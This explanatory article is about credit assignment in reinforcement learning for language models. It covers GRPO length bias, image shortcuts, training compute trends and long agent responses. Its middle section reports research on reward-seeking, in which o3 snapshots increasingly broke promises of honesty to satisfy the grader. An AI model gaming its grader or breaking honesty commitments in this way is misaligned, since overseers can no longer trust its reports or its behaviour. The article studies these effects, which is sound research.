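A trait can depend on an earlier choice, although the formula treats it as a free choice. Suppose a model works carefully on half its attempts and hastily on the rest, and succeeds in 80% of careful attempts and 40% of hasty ones. It writes "let me double-check" in 90% of careful attempts and 10% of hasty ones, without checking anything. Responses with the phrase succeed 76% of the time and those without it 44%. If training raises the share of careful attempts to 90%, the share of responses with the phrase rises from 50% to 82%.

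The phrase spreads because it comes with the careful method, and it would spread even if every token received its true advantage. Equal credit isn't responsible, because with a baseline of 0.6 it gives careful attempts an average of +0.2 whether or not they include the phrase, and the two effects cancel.

Equal credit adds noise. In a small batch, the phrase may happen to appear in more of the successful careful attempts, and the update then strengthens it even though it did not help.

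When a trait itself raises the reward, its true advantage is positive, so better credit assignment would strengthen it faster, even if the developer never wanted it. The developer can only fix this by changing what gets rewarded.

In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 32,688 questions about several images from 19 public benchmarks and found that one image, or the question alone, was enough to answer 24.2% of them. On those questions, a model that looks at one image gets the same reward as a model that compares them all. Reliance on one image also shows up on questions that do need several, where 75–85% of the wrong answers from three models matched an answer that the same model gave when it could see only one image. Wrong options picked at random would match about half the time.

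The team's remedy, cross-image credit assignment, compares each token's probability given all the images with its probability given only the most helpful one. It then gives more credit to tokens that depend on several images. The method raised the scores of three open models by 2.6 to 6.0 points, more than twice the gain from any of five other reinforcement learning methods on the same data.

The reward was part of the problem, along with the coarse credit that the method's name suggests. A shortcut that produces the right answer has a positive advantage, so even exact token values would reinforce it. The method works because its designers added a preference for answers that draw on several images, a preference the reward did not include.

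### Length under GRPO

GRPO can also make wrong answers longer, and here the fault does lie in how it assigns credit. The original version divides each response's loss by that response's own length. Suppose a solution has gone wrong beyond repair. The model can stop at 100 tokens or ramble on to 1,000, and in both cases the response gets an advantage of −1. Without the division, the two choices receive the same penalty and the effects cancel. With it, stopping receives −0.01 and continuing −0.001. If the two are equally likely, the average gradient for the logit of continuing is

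$$0.25 \times (-0.001 + 0.01) = +0.00225$$

so training teaches the model to draw out its failures. When a solution is certain to succeed, the same calculation favours stopping early. In both situations the true advantage of either choice is zero, and more rollouts don't remove the error.

Zhao and colleagues' on-policy SFT learned only from successful solutions, so dividing each solution's loss by its length could only favour short ones, and training collapsed. DAPO avoids this problem by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group of sampled responses, which gives every token the same weight.

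Responses may still grow longer for other reasons. Longer reasoning often solves more problems, in which case the developer wants the growth. A reward model may also score long answers higher regardless of quality, and changing how GRPO divides the loss wouldn't help with that.

### Models that follow the grader

A grader scores the model's responses, and the model can also earn reward by working out which responses will score highly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they measure it by changing what a model has learned about its grader.

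Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party rewards, not how models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both copies then worked on coding tasks in which they had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise.

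The team applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The table shows how often each snapshot broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards completion (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader when the documents they trained on set it against users or leadership. The team tested this on 14 coding evaluations, using matters of style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The preference changed little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership. The growing effect therefore seems specific to the grader, rather than a result of later models responding more strongly to any documents they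 train on, although its strength varied between evaluations.

The early snapshot is harder to interpret, because both sets of documents made it break fewer promises than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

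The finding may not apply to all reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with public snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning with checked answers. The two models differ in too many ways to say why only one showed the effect.

Better credit assignment probably wouldn't prevent reward-seeking. Correctly working out what the grader checks raises the reward, so the tokens in which a model does this have a positive advantage. Even a grader that rewards exactly what the developer wants might not prevent it, because a model that follows the grader would behave identically to one that follows the developer and earn the same reward.

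Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Researchers can use it to measure and compare the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simplified case shows how this could happen. Suppose training consists of 100 updates, and each update in which a habit is useful multiplies the habit's odds by 1.1. If all 100 updates take place in one environment, the odds of a trick that works only there and the odds of a general strategy, such as reward-seeking, both grow about 14,000-fold, so whichever was more common at the start remains more common. If the updates are spread evenly over 50 environments, each trick is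 useful in only two updates and its odds grow by 21%, while the general strategy is useful in all 100. A general strategy that started at odds of 1 to 10,000 would then end up in 58% of responses.

In *Physics of RL*'s mathematical toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. The boundary where it takes over is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. This result, like the example, is a hypothesis about real training. The example's conclusion depends on a strategy learned in one environment carrying over fully to the others.

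### What developers report using

OpenAI's 2022 report on InstructGPT included an early large-scale comparison of SFT and RLHF. People preferred the RLHF model's answers to those of an SFT model with 175 billion parameters about 73% of the time. OpenAI also used contractors' rankings to train the RLHF model but not the SFT model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of sampling from that of extra human data. The reinforcement learning stage took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3.

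DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 made outcome rewards the standard for training reasoning. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a pretrained model without SFT. A program checked the model's final answers or ran its code, and a small extra reward encouraged the right format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek trained R1 with SFT, then reinforcement learning, then SFT on selected samples, and then a final round of reinforcement learning.

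The report also explains why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too expensive at scale. They also expected the policy to exploit the reward model, which they would then have to keep retraining. They still thought such models were useful for choosing the best of several finished responses. Developers rarely describe failed attempts, but this account gives no numbers, so others can't tell how close the method came to working.

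Most later work has made the same choice. Yang and colleagues found in their survey that methods without a critic dominate current practice and that nearly all methods base credit on the final result. This shows that simple credit assignment works well enough to be worth using, but not that it works best. A method can also become popular because it is easy to run, and few developers have published a large-scale comparison.

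By 2026 reinforcement learning had become one of the most expensive parts of training. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares the processor time that went into pretraining and reinforcement learning for three open models:

| Model | Pretraining (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (million GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 0.05 |
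| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 | about 0.44 | about 4 |

The last ratio is an estimate, because the developer, Thinking Machines, reported how long pretraining took but not how many processors it used. Lambert also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the share for pretraining fell from 67% to 7%, and the share for reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

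Much of the processor time in reinforcement learning goes into generating rollouts, the responses sampled from the model. Lambert gives no exact share but notes that reinforcement learning accounts for a smaller share of training's arithmetic than of its processor time. Generating a response one token at a time leaves much of a processor's capacity idle, whereas training on a finished response handles all its tokens in parallel.

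Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of asynchronous reinforcement learning on 10,500 processors, which produced more than 100 million rollouts. That comes to about four minutes of one processor's time per rollout, including the weight updates. The company reports that the model kept improving as it used more computation, with no sign of levelling off.

A report like this is good evidence that a recipe can work at large scale, but it doesn't show much about which part of the recipe was responsible. Developers choose which runs and test results to publish, and they are unlikely to repeat a run of 7 million GPU-hours to try a different credit rule.

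Some 2026 recipes use token-level feedback, but at a later stage. Developers train several specialist models, often with reinforcement learning, and then use them as teachers for a single student through on-policy distillation. According to Lambert, MiMo-V2-Flash introduced this approach, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra adopted it. Reflection AI also used on-policy distillation to merge Beam's specialists. Training the specialists on outcome rewards still raises the same credit assignment problem.

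### From 500 tokens to 100,000

The problem has grown because responses have become much longer. Zhang gives these typical lengths:

| Setting | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Early RLHF | about 500 |
| Hard competition mathematics | 10,000 to over 30,000 |
| Agents that use tools over many turns | 100,000 to over 500,000 |

DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025 problems, and in one test of software engineering, agents used about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns.

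A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the response is. The pass-or-fail results of 100 million rollouts would fit into 12.5 megabytes.

Suppose a fifth of all tokens are real choices, as in Qwen3-8B's mathematical reasoning, and only one of those choices decides the result. A 500-token response then has 100 choices, and a 23,000-token response has 4,600. If the choices are about equally uncertain, giving every token equal credit requires 46 times as many long responses as short ones for the same precision. Each long response is also 46 times as long, so the model has to generate about 2,100 times as many tokens. This estimate is pessimistic because a long solution usually has many points at which a better choice would help.

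Agents also make choices of very different kinds. A single wrong tool call in the third turn can ruin a task, and equal credit penalises dozens of sensible later actions as much as the mistake. Tools produce part of the text, so the policy didn't choose it, but everything the policy writes afterwards depends on it. Researchers increasingly study these tasks. Of the 56 credit assignment methods that Zhang counted up to July 2026, 21 were for reasoning, 31 were wholly or partly for agents that interact with an environment, and four were for several agents working together.
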